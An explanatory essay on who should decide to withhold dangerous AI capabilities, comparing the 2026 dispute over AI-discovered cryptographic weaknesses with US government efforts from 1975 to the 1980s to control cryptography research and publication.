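# Who should decide to withhold dangerous AI capabilities: lessons from the era of cryptography controls

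## The question and the background it needs

In December 2026 several American AI companies held findings about weaknesses in the encryption that protects much of the internet, and the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly wanted a say in who could see them. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both build frontier models (AI models at or near the most capable of their time), announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of this encryption while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 5 December 2026). The NSA breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. Unnamed sources told Reuters that it was considering rules to give it a first look at significant code-breaking findings and to require security clearances for sensitive work (*US NSA weighing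 restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). Should the developer or the state decide what to hold back, and on what terms?

The United States had faced a similar question before. From the mid-1970s to 2000, its government tried to limit the publication and export of cryptography, the science of making codes, after university researchers entered a field that governments had long kept to themselves. Officials used secrecy orders, export licences and a voluntary review of papers, and in the 1990s researchers challenged the licence rules in court. Both episodes concern a dual-use capability, meaning knowledge, software or skill that serves both protection and attack. Someone who learns how a code fails can read other people's messages or warn its users to replace it.

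### Where a capability can be withheld, and by whom

Withholding means deciding not to research, publish, release or give general access to a capability that exists or is within reach. These are four separate decisions, and there was an example of each in 2026.

The earliest decision is whether to do the research at all. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News. Researchers can also do the work and withhold the results. In July, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. In December, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods.

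Once a model is finished, someone must also decide whether to release it. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Lastly, a developer can release a model but restrict who gets its strongest abilities. OpenAI planned to limit its Astra model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A developer can restrict access this way only while it runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the decision to release one also decides who gets access.

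Stopping a project early leaves less for spies to steal, but it also leaves defenders with less knowledge and no warning. A finding can support a warning even if it is unpublished. On 2 December, NSA (2026) urged the owners of systems that hold national security information to replace older encryption immediately, citing the AI companies' discoveries without describing them.

Different people or institutions can make each of these choices. A single developer can act alone, as OpenAI did with Astra, or developers can agree on a common practice. An agency can issue an order, require a licence or make a request. A legislature can set the rule in advance, as Congress did with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts information about atomic weapons even when private researchers produce it. A court usually decides last because it must wait for somebody to bring a case. When an agency asks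 and a company agrees, it can be hard to tell who decided. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant its December proposals as formal requirements.

### Three tests for comparing the arrangements

The legitimacy test asks whether the decider had lawful authority, gave reasons, and could be challenged. *Cryptology Goes Public*, by the historian Kahn (1979), describes the case of George Davida, a University of Wisconsin professor who applied for a patent on a cipher device in the 1970s. On the NSA's advice, the Commissioner of Patents ordered Davida to keep the invention secret. The order had lawful authority because a statute gave the commissioner this power. The reasons were weaker, since the NSA's director argued that seeking a patent implied a motive of profit and not of academic freedom. Kahn objected that this left open whether publication would have done any harm. The agency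 backed down after heavy publicity, a remedy that a less newsworthy inventor might not have had.

A decision to withhold a capability is even harder to challenge when outsiders cannot examine what is being withheld. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explained that anyone can check a complete attack, like the one on HAWK, by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. An attack that only speeds up code-breaking may need a formal proof, and human experts must then confirm that it proves the right statement. The public can make neither check if a company or an agency keeps the finding secret.

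The leakage test is whether others obtained what was withheld anyway, by copying, theft or independent discovery, and how soon. The joint statement describes a clear case of independent discovery, since OpenAI would have found weaknesses of its own even if Anthropic had found some and told nobody. The companies withheld the exact dates, so outsiders can't measure the gap. The case is also weak evidence of how quickly a foreign laboratory would follow, because both companies are American and have similar tools.

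The defender test is whether withholding left the people who protect systems better or worse off, and timing matters to the answer. When Anthropic published its attack on HAWK, no production system was affected, and the people weighing HAWK as a standard could consider the result before anyone relied on it. Willison (2026) quotes Green's view that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at code-breaking, because the world is already replacing its older algorithms. Publishing a flaw in encryption that banks use today could leave defenders worse off, because attackers could use the method before the banks changed their systems. Secrecy has a drawback there too. NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, and keeping a flaw secret does not protect messages they have already copied.

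### Ciphers, keys and key length

A cipher is a method for turning readable text into unreadable text and back, using a key. The method can be public, as it is for AES, so long as the key stays secret. The one-time pad is the only absolutely unbreakable cipher, but it needs as much random key as there will ever be text to send. Kahn notes that it is confined to special uses, such as spy messages, because distributing so much key is impossible. Every other cipher depends on making the attacker's work too long to be worthwhile.

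The simplest attack is to try every key. Computers store a key as a string of binary digits, or bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A machine that tests a billion keys a second would take a little over three days to try every 48-bit key, about 2.3 years to try every 56-bit key, and about 585 years to try every 64-bit key.

Key length was at issue in the first public dispute over American encryption, which concerned the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the government adopted for civilian use in 1977. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in a history for *Stanford* magazine, uses declassified NSA documents to show that the agency tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56 bits, which gave an attacker 1/256 as many keys to try as 64 bits would have.

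Doubling the length of a key squares the number of possible keys, which led Kahn to argue that code-makers can always stay ahead of code-breakers. The argument holds only if the attacker has no shortcut, meaning a weakness that lets them succeed with far fewer trials than the key length suggests. Cryptanalysis, or code-breaking, is the search for such weaknesses. A longer key works well against faster computers but may work poorly against a mathematical weakness, which is the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI reported.

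### Public-key cryptography

In older ciphers the same key encrypts and decrypts a message, so two people must share a secret key before they can communicate secretly. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed a way round this called public-key cryptography, in which each person has two mathematically related keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to its owner, but only the private key can decrypt it. The owner can also sign a message with the private key, so that anyone can verify the signature with the public key and nobody else can forge it.

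The RSA system, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1977, shows how this works. Suppose the owner of a key chooses two prime numbers, 2 and 11, and publishes their product, 22, together with the number 3. To send the message 4, a correspondent computes 4³ = 64, divides by 22 and sends the remainder, 20. The owner holds a private number, 7, and computes 20⁷, which leaves the original message, 4, as the remainder on division by 22. The owner found 7 using the primes, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (2 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 10. Anyone who can split 22 into 2 and 11 can therefore work out the private number.

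Splitting 22 into its prime factors is easy, but real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and RSA is safe only while splitting their product is too slow to be practical. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster, would remove that protection. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) defines post-quantum cryptography as algorithms designed to withstand such machines. The new standards rest on different mathematics, and the joint statement describes them as free of the weaknesses that the two companies found. This is why a warning prompted by AI took the form of advice about quantum computers.

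### One agency with two missions

NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* describes the agency's two jobs: signals intelligence, which means gathering information from foreign communications, and cybersecurity, which includes protecting the American military's communications. Both jobs rely on the same mathematics, and they often conflict. A strong cipher that protects an American bank will also protect a foreign army that adopts it, and an agency that discovers a flaw must choose between exploiting it and having it repaired.

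The conflict surfaced over DES. According to Kahn, the NSA's code-breakers wanted a cipher weak enough to solve when foreigners used it, while its code-makers wanted one that Americans could trust. In the end, one part of the cipher was strengthened and the key was shortened. Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, later told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the same decision again, he would care more about how quickly researchers could supply encryption to protect company and government information. He cited the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter jet. His judgment, made with decades of hindsight, does not prove that the NSA chose wrongly in 1977, but it does show how much an agency's view of defenders' needs can depend on which of its missions dominates at the time.

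### The legal terms

An export control is a rule requiring a licence before an item or technical information goes to foreigners. In the 1970s the US government listed cipher machines as munitions, alongside guns and warships. To sell one abroad, a company needed a licence from the State Department, which consulted the Defense Department before deciding. The rules also covered "technical data". Kahn found that they defined this term very broadly, to include unclassified information useful for designing or operating a listed item.

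US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, now called a deemed export. The arms regulations of the 1970s already covered disclosures to foreigners at plant visits and symposia. Read literally, they required a scientist to get government approval before giving a talk on ciphers in New York if the audience included a visiting Canadian. Kahn thought no court had ever tested them.

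The First Amendment is an obstacle to a rule of that kind because US courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. A prior restraint is a government order or licence rule that stops speech before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban. The government can overcome the presumption, but the presumption protects speech, so much of the litigation of the 1990s depended on whether computer code counts as speech. The presumption also offers little help when officials only make a request, because there is usually no order for a court to review if a company agrees to pause its research.

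### Timeline, 1975 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1975 | The National Bureau of Standards publishes the proposed DES for comment. |
| 1976 | Diffie and Hellman publish "New Directions in Cryptography". |
| July 1977 | DES becomes the official civilian cipher. An NSA employee, J. A. Meyer, warns an engineers' institute that publishing cryptography papers may break arms-export rules. |
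| October 1977 | Hellman presents the Stanford group's work at a conference despite the warning. |
| 1978 | The Commissioner of Patents issues secrecy orders on Davida's device and a voice scrambler; the government soon lifts both. |
| 1980s | Researchers send papers to the NSA for voluntary prepublication review, a system that lasted a decade by Corrigan-Gibbs's account. |
| 1991 | Phil Zimmermann releases PGP, a free encryption program. |
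| 1993 | The Clinton administration proposes the Clipper chip, a form of key escrow, in which the government can obtain a copy of the key that unlocks encrypted messages. |
| May 1999 | A federal appeals panel rules against export licensing of encryption source code. |
| January 2000 | The Commerce Department relaxes most export limits on commercial encryption. |
| 2015 | Researchers show that many websites still accept the short keys of the export-control era. |
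| May 2017 | The WannaCry attack spreads through a Windows flaw that the NSA had exploited in secret. |
| February 2019 | OpenAI holds back the full version of its GPT-2 language model and begins a staged release. |
| Summer 2026 | The Trump administration and AI companies begin private talks about encryption, by VandeHei's account. |
| 28 July 2026 | Anthropic publishes its attacks on HAWK and reduced AES. |
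| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI announces limits on access to Astra's strongest cybersecurity capabilities. |
| October to November 2026 | Anthropic's cryptography research stalls in October and Google's in November, according to Geo News. |
| 2 December 2026 | The NSA calls for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. |
| 5 December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI issue their joint statement. |
| 6 December 2026 | Reuters reports the NSA's proposed rules for AI code-breaking research. |

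## 1975 to 1980: the first attempts to stop publication

The NSA had a near-monopoly on cryptography in the United States from the early 1950s until about 1970. In *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a set of secret lectures for new NSA staff, Boak (1981) explained that this ended as American companies saw a market for cipher machines, banks began to worry about computer fraud, and the Privacy Act of 1974 required federal agencies to protect the records they held on citizens. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman published their proposal for public-key cryptography. According to an internal NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the agency accepted that they had used no classified material but still regarded their technique as classified.

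The agency took this odd position because, as Boak told his students, a British colleague had put forward the same idea about five years earlier and both governments had studied it in secret ever since. Secrecy therefore lasted only about five years before outsiders found the idea independently, and it did little for defenders in that time because the NSA had not adopted the method. Boak doubted that large numbers would always be hard to factor, thought keys of about 1,000 bits were cumbersome, and pointed out that an impostor could hand out a false public key. In 1981 he was still not ready to call the method the wave of the future. By 2014, according to Corrigan-Gibbs, RSA secured most encrypted internet traffic.

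The NSA had also missed a chance to obstruct RSA. It reviewed grant applications to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American university research, and approved the one for the grant that Rivest later used to develop the system. To stop research at this stage, the agency had to guess where it would lead, and the application was so general that the reviewers "did not spot the threat", in the words of the internal history.

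### What each side feared

The NSA worried most about foreign governments whose ciphers it could break. Wallerstein explained in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) that published research might show those governments the weaknesses in their ciphers or give them ciphers that the NSA could not easily solve. It might also reveal something about American codes, which stayed in use for decades. Some encoding equipment still in service in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing codes meant to last until 2030. Boak thought academics were more likely to educate foreign targets than to endanger American systems. He told his students not to think only of the Soviet Union, which already had sophisticated cryptography, because other countries had much more to learn.

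Hellman accepted part of this argument. In a 1977 memo to Stanford's lawyer, he acknowledged that tight control of cryptography had been enormously useful to the Allies in the Second World War. But he argued that businesses now depended on computers and that weak commercial cryptography had become a threat to national security. He had tried to avoid subjects the NSA considered sensitive, but its staff would not tell him which ones they were.

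By 1980 he was arguing that strong public encryption was in the United States' best interest. Only poorer nations still lacked secure equipment, he wrote, and they were improving quickly, while the United States was the most computerised country in the world and had the most to lose. The NSA had evidence that supported his claim about American vulnerability. By the early 1970s, Boak recorded, officials had confirmed that the Soviet embassy in Washington was intercepting American communications on a large scale, and they realised that defence contractors' technical information was exposed too. They moved some sensitive government circuits from microwave links to cable, and to protect ordinary telephone traffic they turned to DES, the only unclassified cipher the government had approved.

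### Meyer's letter and Stanford's advice

Joseph Meyer wrote his letter in July 1977, on Inman's first day as NSA director. He sent it to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium where Hellman's group would speak. Meyer wrote that the institute and its authors might be prosecuted under laws on arms trafficking, atomic secrets and classified information. He did not name Hellman, but he listed the journal issues that contained Hellman's articles. He gave only his home address, and two reporters from the magazine *Science* later discovered that he worked for the NSA.

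Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, reviewed the laws that might apply. The government could classify information under an executive order or the Atomic Energy Act, but neither seemed to prevent anyone from publishing unclassified research on ciphers. The remaining law, the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, could be read broadly enough to treat a public talk about ciphers as an export of arms, but a prosecution might well fail on First Amendment grounds. Schwartz concluded that Hellman could legally publish. Hellman later recalled Schwartz adding that Stanford would defend him in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

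Schwartz gave this opinion three days before the symposium. He also advised against letting two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers. They were not Stanford employees, so the university might struggle to justify paying their legal bills, and a long court case would be harder on a student than on a professor with tenure. Both wanted to speak anyway but changed their minds after talking to their families. On 10 October they stood on stage at Cornell University while Hellman presented their work, and the government took no action.

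The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in April 1978 that Meyer had acted solely as a member of the IEEE, without prompting from any NSA official. Its staff had interviewed scientists inside and outside government and read more than 200 pages of documents. The House Committee on Government Operations repeated the finding without disputing it in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The full Senate study was classified, so outsiders could not check its reasoning, but neither committee's account contains evidence against it. The NSA should therefore not be blamed for Meyer's threat.

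The letter still had some effect, since it kept two students from giving their own talks. A private individual with no authority could do this because nobody knew what the arms rules meant. The senators found no government harassment of researchers, but they found that vague regulations had created uncertainty that harmed scholarship.

### The Justice Department's opinion on the arms rules

On 11 May 1978 John Harmon, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sent an opinion to Frank Press, the president's science adviser. The House Committee on Government Operations quotes him as finding the existing arms rules "unconstitutional insofar as they establish a prior restraint" on cryptographic ideas that private scientists and mathematicians had developed. But he wrote that a requirement to submit papers for review before publication might be constitutional if it had procedural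 safeguards and precisely drawn guidelines.

Harmon had few precedents. The closest parallel he could find was the Atomic Energy Act, and apparently nobody had challenged that law's information controls on First Amendment grounds. Later in 1978, a federal appeals court decided *United States v. Edler Industries*, a case about unlicensed exports of technical data on rocket and missile parts. The court upheld the controls by reading them narrowly, to cover only data significantly related to specific items on the munitions list. The Office of Legal Counsel replied that the ruling helped with blueprints for military equipment but did not settle whether the controls could apply to cryptographic ideas.

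Inman and the lawyers at the NSA and the Defense Department disagreed with Harmon. Inman told the House committee that Harmon's opinion did not bind his agency, and that each side had hired lawyers to write "opinions that will support the positions you have taken". He was right that the opinion was advice and not a court judgment, and that *Edler* gave him some support.

The secrecy of the opinion is harder to defend. The Justice Department never published it, and Press treated it as confidential advice, so researchers could not cite it for 21 months, until a House subcommittee put it on the public record in February 1980. Anyone who received a warning like Meyer's during that time would not have known that the Justice Department doubted the rule behind it. This seriously failed the legitimacy test, because people cannot easily challenge a rule when officials hide the best argument against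 it.

The State Department, which ran the arms controls, issued a clarification the same month. General mathematics and basic theoretical research needed no licence, but algorithms "purporting to have advanced cryptologic application" did. The department also said that nobody had to submit work for review before publishing it in the United States. But the rule on talks to foreigners stayed in force, and the department said it covered informal discussions. A mathematician could therefore publish an algorithm in a journal that foreigners could buy, but might need a licence to explain it to a foreign colleague.

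The risk had some basis in practice. Also in February 1980, the Commerce Department used its separate export rules to make the organisers of a California conference on computer memory withdraw their invitations to Soviet and East European scientists.

### Secrecy orders on two inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave officials a much firmer power, but only over patent applicants. If the head of a defence agency believed that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents had to order the inventor to keep it secret. An inventor who disobeyed risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. In fiscal year 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to defence agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Only 43 of those orders covered applications not already marked as classified.

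The law let inventors appeal secrecy orders to the Secretary of Commerce, but no secretary had ruled on an appeal since at least 1958. Inventors had brought three, and each time the government withdrew the order before the secretary ruled. The House Committee on Government Operations found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate.

George Davida received his secrecy order on 21 April 1978. It gave no reason or end date and did not explain how to appeal. Davida pointed out that a university could hardly keep such a secret. His department's secretary might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked for it, and he had included some of the material in a grant proposal. The government still expected him to name everyone he had sent the report to, which would have drawn in his colleagues. After newspapers reported the story, the Patent Office cancelled the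 order in June with a one-paragraph document. Inman later called the episode a bureaucratic error, because the work had already appeared in the open literature and a middle-level employee had been able to make the decision alone.

The second order covered a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle had designed to stop eavesdroppers from listening to telephone and radio conversations. Inman's reviewers disagreed about whether the device threatened national security, and he authorised the order himself because he thought the agency should err on the side of caution. Nicolai publicly accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy, and the Patent Office lifted the order on 11 October 1978.

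For almost six months, the NSA had held back a product whose purpose was to protect people, over a suspicion that had divided its own experts. Boak privately told his students that officials could claim irreparable harm where there was little or none. He gave as an example "past insistence on patent secrecy for trivial devices", without naming the devices.

The NSA began to require a board of senior employees to approve any request for a new secrecy order, and in a single year it cancelled 62 old ones. By 1980 it had seven left, six of which covered inventions from the 1930s, including four by William Friedman, the army's leading cryptologist. Secrecy orders suited machines that few people outside the government had ever seen, but they were a poor way to control research that a professor had already shared.

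### The dispute over research grants

Officials could also influence research by funding it or refusing to. In 1975 a researcher with ties to the NSA told the NSF that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. The foundation's lawyers looked for such a law and found none. On 20 April 1977 David Boak and another NSA official visited Fred Weingarten, who ran the relevant NSF programme, and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. Weingarten told them that the foundation's lawyers had already checked. According to his notes, one of the visitors later said they would have to get a law passed.

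Weingarten agreed to send the NSA any cryptography proposals he received, provided it gave reasons for its comments. He would not accept a review that amounted to "Don't support this but I can't tell you why". Three weeks later, an NSA official thanked the foundation for agreeing to consider the security implications of grants. Weingarten's superior, John Pasta, wrote to his own managers that he had not agreed to this. The Senate committee concluded in 1978 that the NSA had not pressed the foundation to refuse grants.

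That conclusion was out of date by 1980. On 14 August an NSF official telephoned Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, to say that the foundation would not fund parts of his latest proposal. When Adleman asked why, the official called it an "interagency matter". Inman rang the next day to explain that the NSA wanted to fund the work itself. Adleman did not want the money because he feared that the NSA might classify his results and cut off his funds if he objected, and that he would have no way to appeal.

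Inman told *Science* that the agency simply wanted to start its own funding programme and had found two suitable proposals, Adleman's and one from Rivest. But Wallerstein reported that Inman had given the foundation a different reason in letters that summer, writing that open publication of the probable results would seriously harm national security. Both explanations could be true, but researchers had good reason to care which one mattered more.

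Both men eventually got NSF grants. Adleman's, in December 1980, required him to report any results that might need classification and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant and negotiated a milder version, so his money did not arrive until September 1981. Boak described government funding as a wedge that nobody had yet driven with much force. He thought grant officers blunted it because most of them came from universities and sympathised with academic freedom. The NSA had no legal authority over research that the NSF paid for, so the outcome depended on how firmly those officers resisted the agency.

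### The NSA's public argument

Inman was the first NSA director to argue his agency's case in public. He gave an interview to *Science* in October 1978 and addressed the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association in January 1979. He said the NSA would not intercept messages if it did not sometimes break codes, but talented scholars who published freely were likely to repeat some of those successes, and foreign governments would then improve their ciphers. He also complained that the government had almost no power to prevent this, because no law he knew of restricted the publication of private cryptographic research inside the United States.

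He argued that any restriction on publishing in the United States should cover only a central core of critical information, under criteria as clear as secrecy allowed. He thought a general ban would be a disservice to everyone. Under his proposal, the government would carry the burden of proof, obtain approval from a court, perhaps a special one that could handle secrets, and compensate anyone who lost money. These terms were much fairer than those of the Invention Secrecy Act, under which an official's opinion was enough to impose secrecy. If Congress had enacted them, they would have met much of the legitimacy test.

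Inman said that he could not give detailed evidence of harm without revealing what he wanted to protect. At a House hearing in March 1980 he offered a partial remedy. He said that the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which American publications had caused the NSA to lose information, and that other members could ask the committee for its conclusions. This would have let elected representatives, but not the affected researchers, check the claim. The agency's fear was evidently sincere, because Boak, who had no public to persuade, told his own staff in lectures that there was a consensus inside the agency that unrestrained academic work could harm its mission. His lectures do not show how large the harm was.

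Boak also described the agency's attempts to compare cryptography with nuclear weapons as half-hearted, since the public saw no comparable danger, and he expected the outcome to depend on the goodwill of academics. Inman had sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but it was "dead on arrival", according to the internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes. Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom. Inman turned instead to a study group of academics, which began meeting in March 1980 to discuss voluntary limits.

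### The House report of December 1980

The House Committee on Government Operations approved its report on 2 December 1980, after a nine-month inquiry. It found no law, policy or regulation that gave the NSA control over cryptographic research, and no evidence that private ideas in the field were "born classified", as atomic secrets were. It said that attempts to restrict such work raised enormous constitutional questions. The committee praised the NSA for cutting its secrecy orders and welcomed the talks with academics, but objected that the study group was accepting on faith that there were threats to national security.

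To show why taking the government's claims on faith was not enough, the committee retold an episode from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. The journalist Ben Bagdikian, who had worked on the *Washington Post*'s defence, recalled that the government saved its gravest example for a private session with a judge. It was an intercepted North Vietnamese order, and the NSA's director said that printing it in a newspaper would endanger American lives. A *Post* reporter then found the same text in a published volume of Senate hearings. The episode is a good reason to want someone independent to check Inman's claims, though it does not prove they were false.

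The report also contains evidence that quiet requests had worked better than legal orders. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, told the subcommittee that the NSA had stopped three articles in three years. One author withdrew a paper on breaking an obsolete cipher machine after agency staff evidently visited him. Scientists at Sandia Laboratories dropped a second paper after pressure on their superiors. The third was Deavours's own study of how Polish codebreakers had solved the German Enigma machine before the Second World War. He sent it to the NSA as a courtesy, and about three months later someone rang to ask him not to publish it because "it would hurt us". He said he was willing to comply but wanted a decent reason. None of the three cases involved a legal order that could be challenged. Deavours, who lost the articles as editor, is the only source for these cases.

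The committee wanted the State Department to rewrite the arms rules to meet Harmon's objections and to explain why DES, a civilian standard, was on the munitions list. It urged the NSF to reject any national security role for the NSA in its cryptography grants, and it wanted the NSA's director to decide personally on every request for a secrecy order. It also told the NSA to stop treating all publication as undesirable, because authors who volunteered their manuscripts would otherwise lose patience. No agency had to follow these recommendations. Cryptography stayed under the arms rules, and in the 1990s researchers went to court over the question Harmon had tried to answer in 1978.

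## 1980 to 1990: voluntary review of papers before publication

In January 1981, a month after the House committee approved its report, a group made up mostly of academics agreed that the NSA could see cryptography papers before publication but not block them. In this process, called prepublication review, an author shows a paper to an agency before publishing it so that the agency can ask for changes. An internal NSA panel had told Inman that he could do nothing, seek a new law, or try to persuade companies and universities to cooperate, according to the agency history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes. The panel thought the damage was too serious to ignore, and Congress had shown no interest in a law, so persuasion was the main option left.

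### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The American Council on Education, which represents universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 at Inman's request, with funding from the NSF. Wallerstein describes nine members: university administrators, NSA general counsel Daniel Schwartz, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies.

In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* (1983), the computer scientist Susan Landau reported that the NSA told the group it preferred a voluntary agreement but might ask Congress for compulsory review. The agency also showed the group two versions of a possible law, which Pierce (1984) describes in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*. One was based on review before publication and the other on criminal penalties afterwards. Both covered any publication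 "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security" and would have made it a crime to publish such work without a licence from the NSA. The agency spoke of protecting a core of information, but Pierce thought the wording would have covered much more.

At first the group did not want national security to limit its choices, but it later accepted the need for some restraint as a working hypothesis. This was the leap of faith that the House committee had complained about. The members had neither sought nor received security clearances, so they could not examine the NSA's evidence or judge how much secrecy was needed. They rejected a compulsory system partly for that reason, and partly because they expected more researchers to cooperate with a voluntary one. Members with clearances might have tested Inman's claims, but they could not have told their colleagues what they found.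 Without clearances, the group was sensible to give the NSA less than it had asked for.

### How the procedure worked

The group approved a two-year trial on 5 January 1981, with only George Davida dissenting. It worked as follows:

1. The NSA consults the technical societies about which subjects it should cover, then invites authors to send it manuscripts.
2. An author who accepts sends the manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
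3. The NSA promptly returns the manuscript with any changes, deletions or delays it proposes, and explains them "to the extent feasible".
4. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by a committee of five. The NSA's director appoints two members and the president's science adviser appoints three.
5. The author and the journal decide what to do. Neither has to take part or comply.

This gave authors far more protection than Davida had under his secrecy order in 1978. The NSA's appointees were a minority on the committee, and an author who lost there could still publish. But officials alone would judge how much explanation was feasible, and the NSA did not have to follow the committee's advice. Landau adds that the committee's members would have had top security clearances, so an author would have had to trust a judgment based on evidence the author could not see.

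Sending a paper to a journal and the NSA at the same time was probably the most useful protection, because the NSA could not delay the paper just by reading it slowly.

The American Mathematical Society agreed to publicise the NSA's requests without endorsing them. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the leading professional body in computer science, encouraged authors to send the agency their papers but did not ask whether they had. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology was already sending the NSA all its cryptography results at the same time as it sent them to other specialists for comment.

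### Objections from Davida and from the NSA

Davida argued in his dissent that it was hard to separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He questioned whether the NSA's efforts to control publication were legal, and cited the Justice Department's 1978 opinion against the arms rules. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue that it needed controls. He wrote that the agency should "perform its mission in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

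He thought that poorly protected private systems were a greater risk to national security than published research. Landau gives an example from 1972 and 1973, when information from unencrypted telephone calls to and from the Department of Agriculture helped the Soviet Union buy record amounts of American grain. An NSF advisory subcommittee took a similar view in July 1981, calling the review system "unnecessary, unprecedented" and likely to discourage American researchers. It saw no more danger in cryptography than in many other areas of basic research, and said the difference was that a single government agency had controlled the field for nearly thirty years.

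NSA officials had their own complaints about the voluntary system. They disliked the precedent it set and saw a danger in reviewing a paper while a journal was already considering it. They worried most that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through and seriously damage national security. They expected this risk to grow as businesses drew more researchers into the field.

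They had good reason to doubt that the scheme could catch such a paper. It depended on authors choosing to submit their work, and the author of a breakthrough has the most to gain from publishing quickly. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told Corrigan-Gibbs that researchers who have made a discovery want people to know about it, so they are not neutral judges of whether to publish.

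Manuscript review also came too late to stop results from spreading. Hellman said that researchers who could not publish their papers would "give 100 talks" before submitting them. In 1977, the inventors of RSA had offered their technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it. Compulsory review of manuscripts alone would have missed this too. An effective compulsory system would have had to cover talks and letters, but the Justice Department had already doubted that the Constitution allowed such control of private research.

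### What the small number of objections shows

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found national security problems in two, according to Wallerstein, who reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how the problems were resolved. Landau counted 35 papers at about the same time and also reported that the agency wanted changes to two. By January 1988, according to Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, researchers had submitted more than 500. The NSA would no longer give exact figures. It said it had asked for changes in "a small number", and at least one researcher had not published some work because of its request.

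Pierce argued in 1984 that the scheme had already failed. He quoted the journalist James Bamford, who had written that the researchers it was meant for "all but officially ignored" it. The figures do not support this. Wallerstein put the field's output at fewer than 100 papers a year, so the 46 papers submitted for review in 1981 and 1982 would have been at least 23% of the total for those years. By the start of 1988, the average was about 70 submissions a year.

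Pierce's stronger argument was that a voluntary system could not guarantee the uniform review that the NSA wanted. He compared it with three earlier attempts at voluntary censorship. During the First World War, the government asked reporters to follow rules of self-censorship, but the information appeared in publications that had not agreed to them. In 1954 the Commerce Department tried, with little success, to persuade businesses not to send unclassified strategic data abroad. Compliance was generally good only in the Second World War, when the Office of Censorship issued a narrow code that named the types of military information that might help the enemy. The war may have contributed as much to that success as the code did, but the example suggests that people cooperate more readily when officials tell them exactly what to hold back, which the NSA's staff had refused to tell Hellman.

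Pierce wanted Congress to replace the arms rules with a limited system of compulsory review that would satisfy the First Amendment. He thought the rules were unconstitutional because, among other things, they did not require a court to review a refusal. But he agreed with the NSA that punishing an author after publication was not enough, because publishing the key to a code does all the damage at once.

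One possible explanation for the low number of objections is that most of the papers were harmless. Inman later gave some support for this view when he told Corrigan-Gibbs that people had adopted the new cryptography more slowly than he expected, so foreigners encrypted less of their traffic than the NSA had projected and the harm was less dramatic than he had feared. But this is evidence about how much encryption people used, and a paper that showed a foreign government how to repair a weak cipher could have done harm without leading more people to use encryption.

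Researchers may also have sent in only papers they expected to pass. Nobody counted the papers that authors kept from the NSA or the projects they dropped. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology routinely sent everything, which would have reduced this effect for one important group, but no source shows how many other institutions did the same.

The NSA also had a reason to object rarely. As Landau observed in 1988, the scheme let the agency follow its competitors' work with little effort, because they sent in their own papers. Every demand for a deletion put that early access at risk, so the agency could have let some worrying papers through to keep receiving others.

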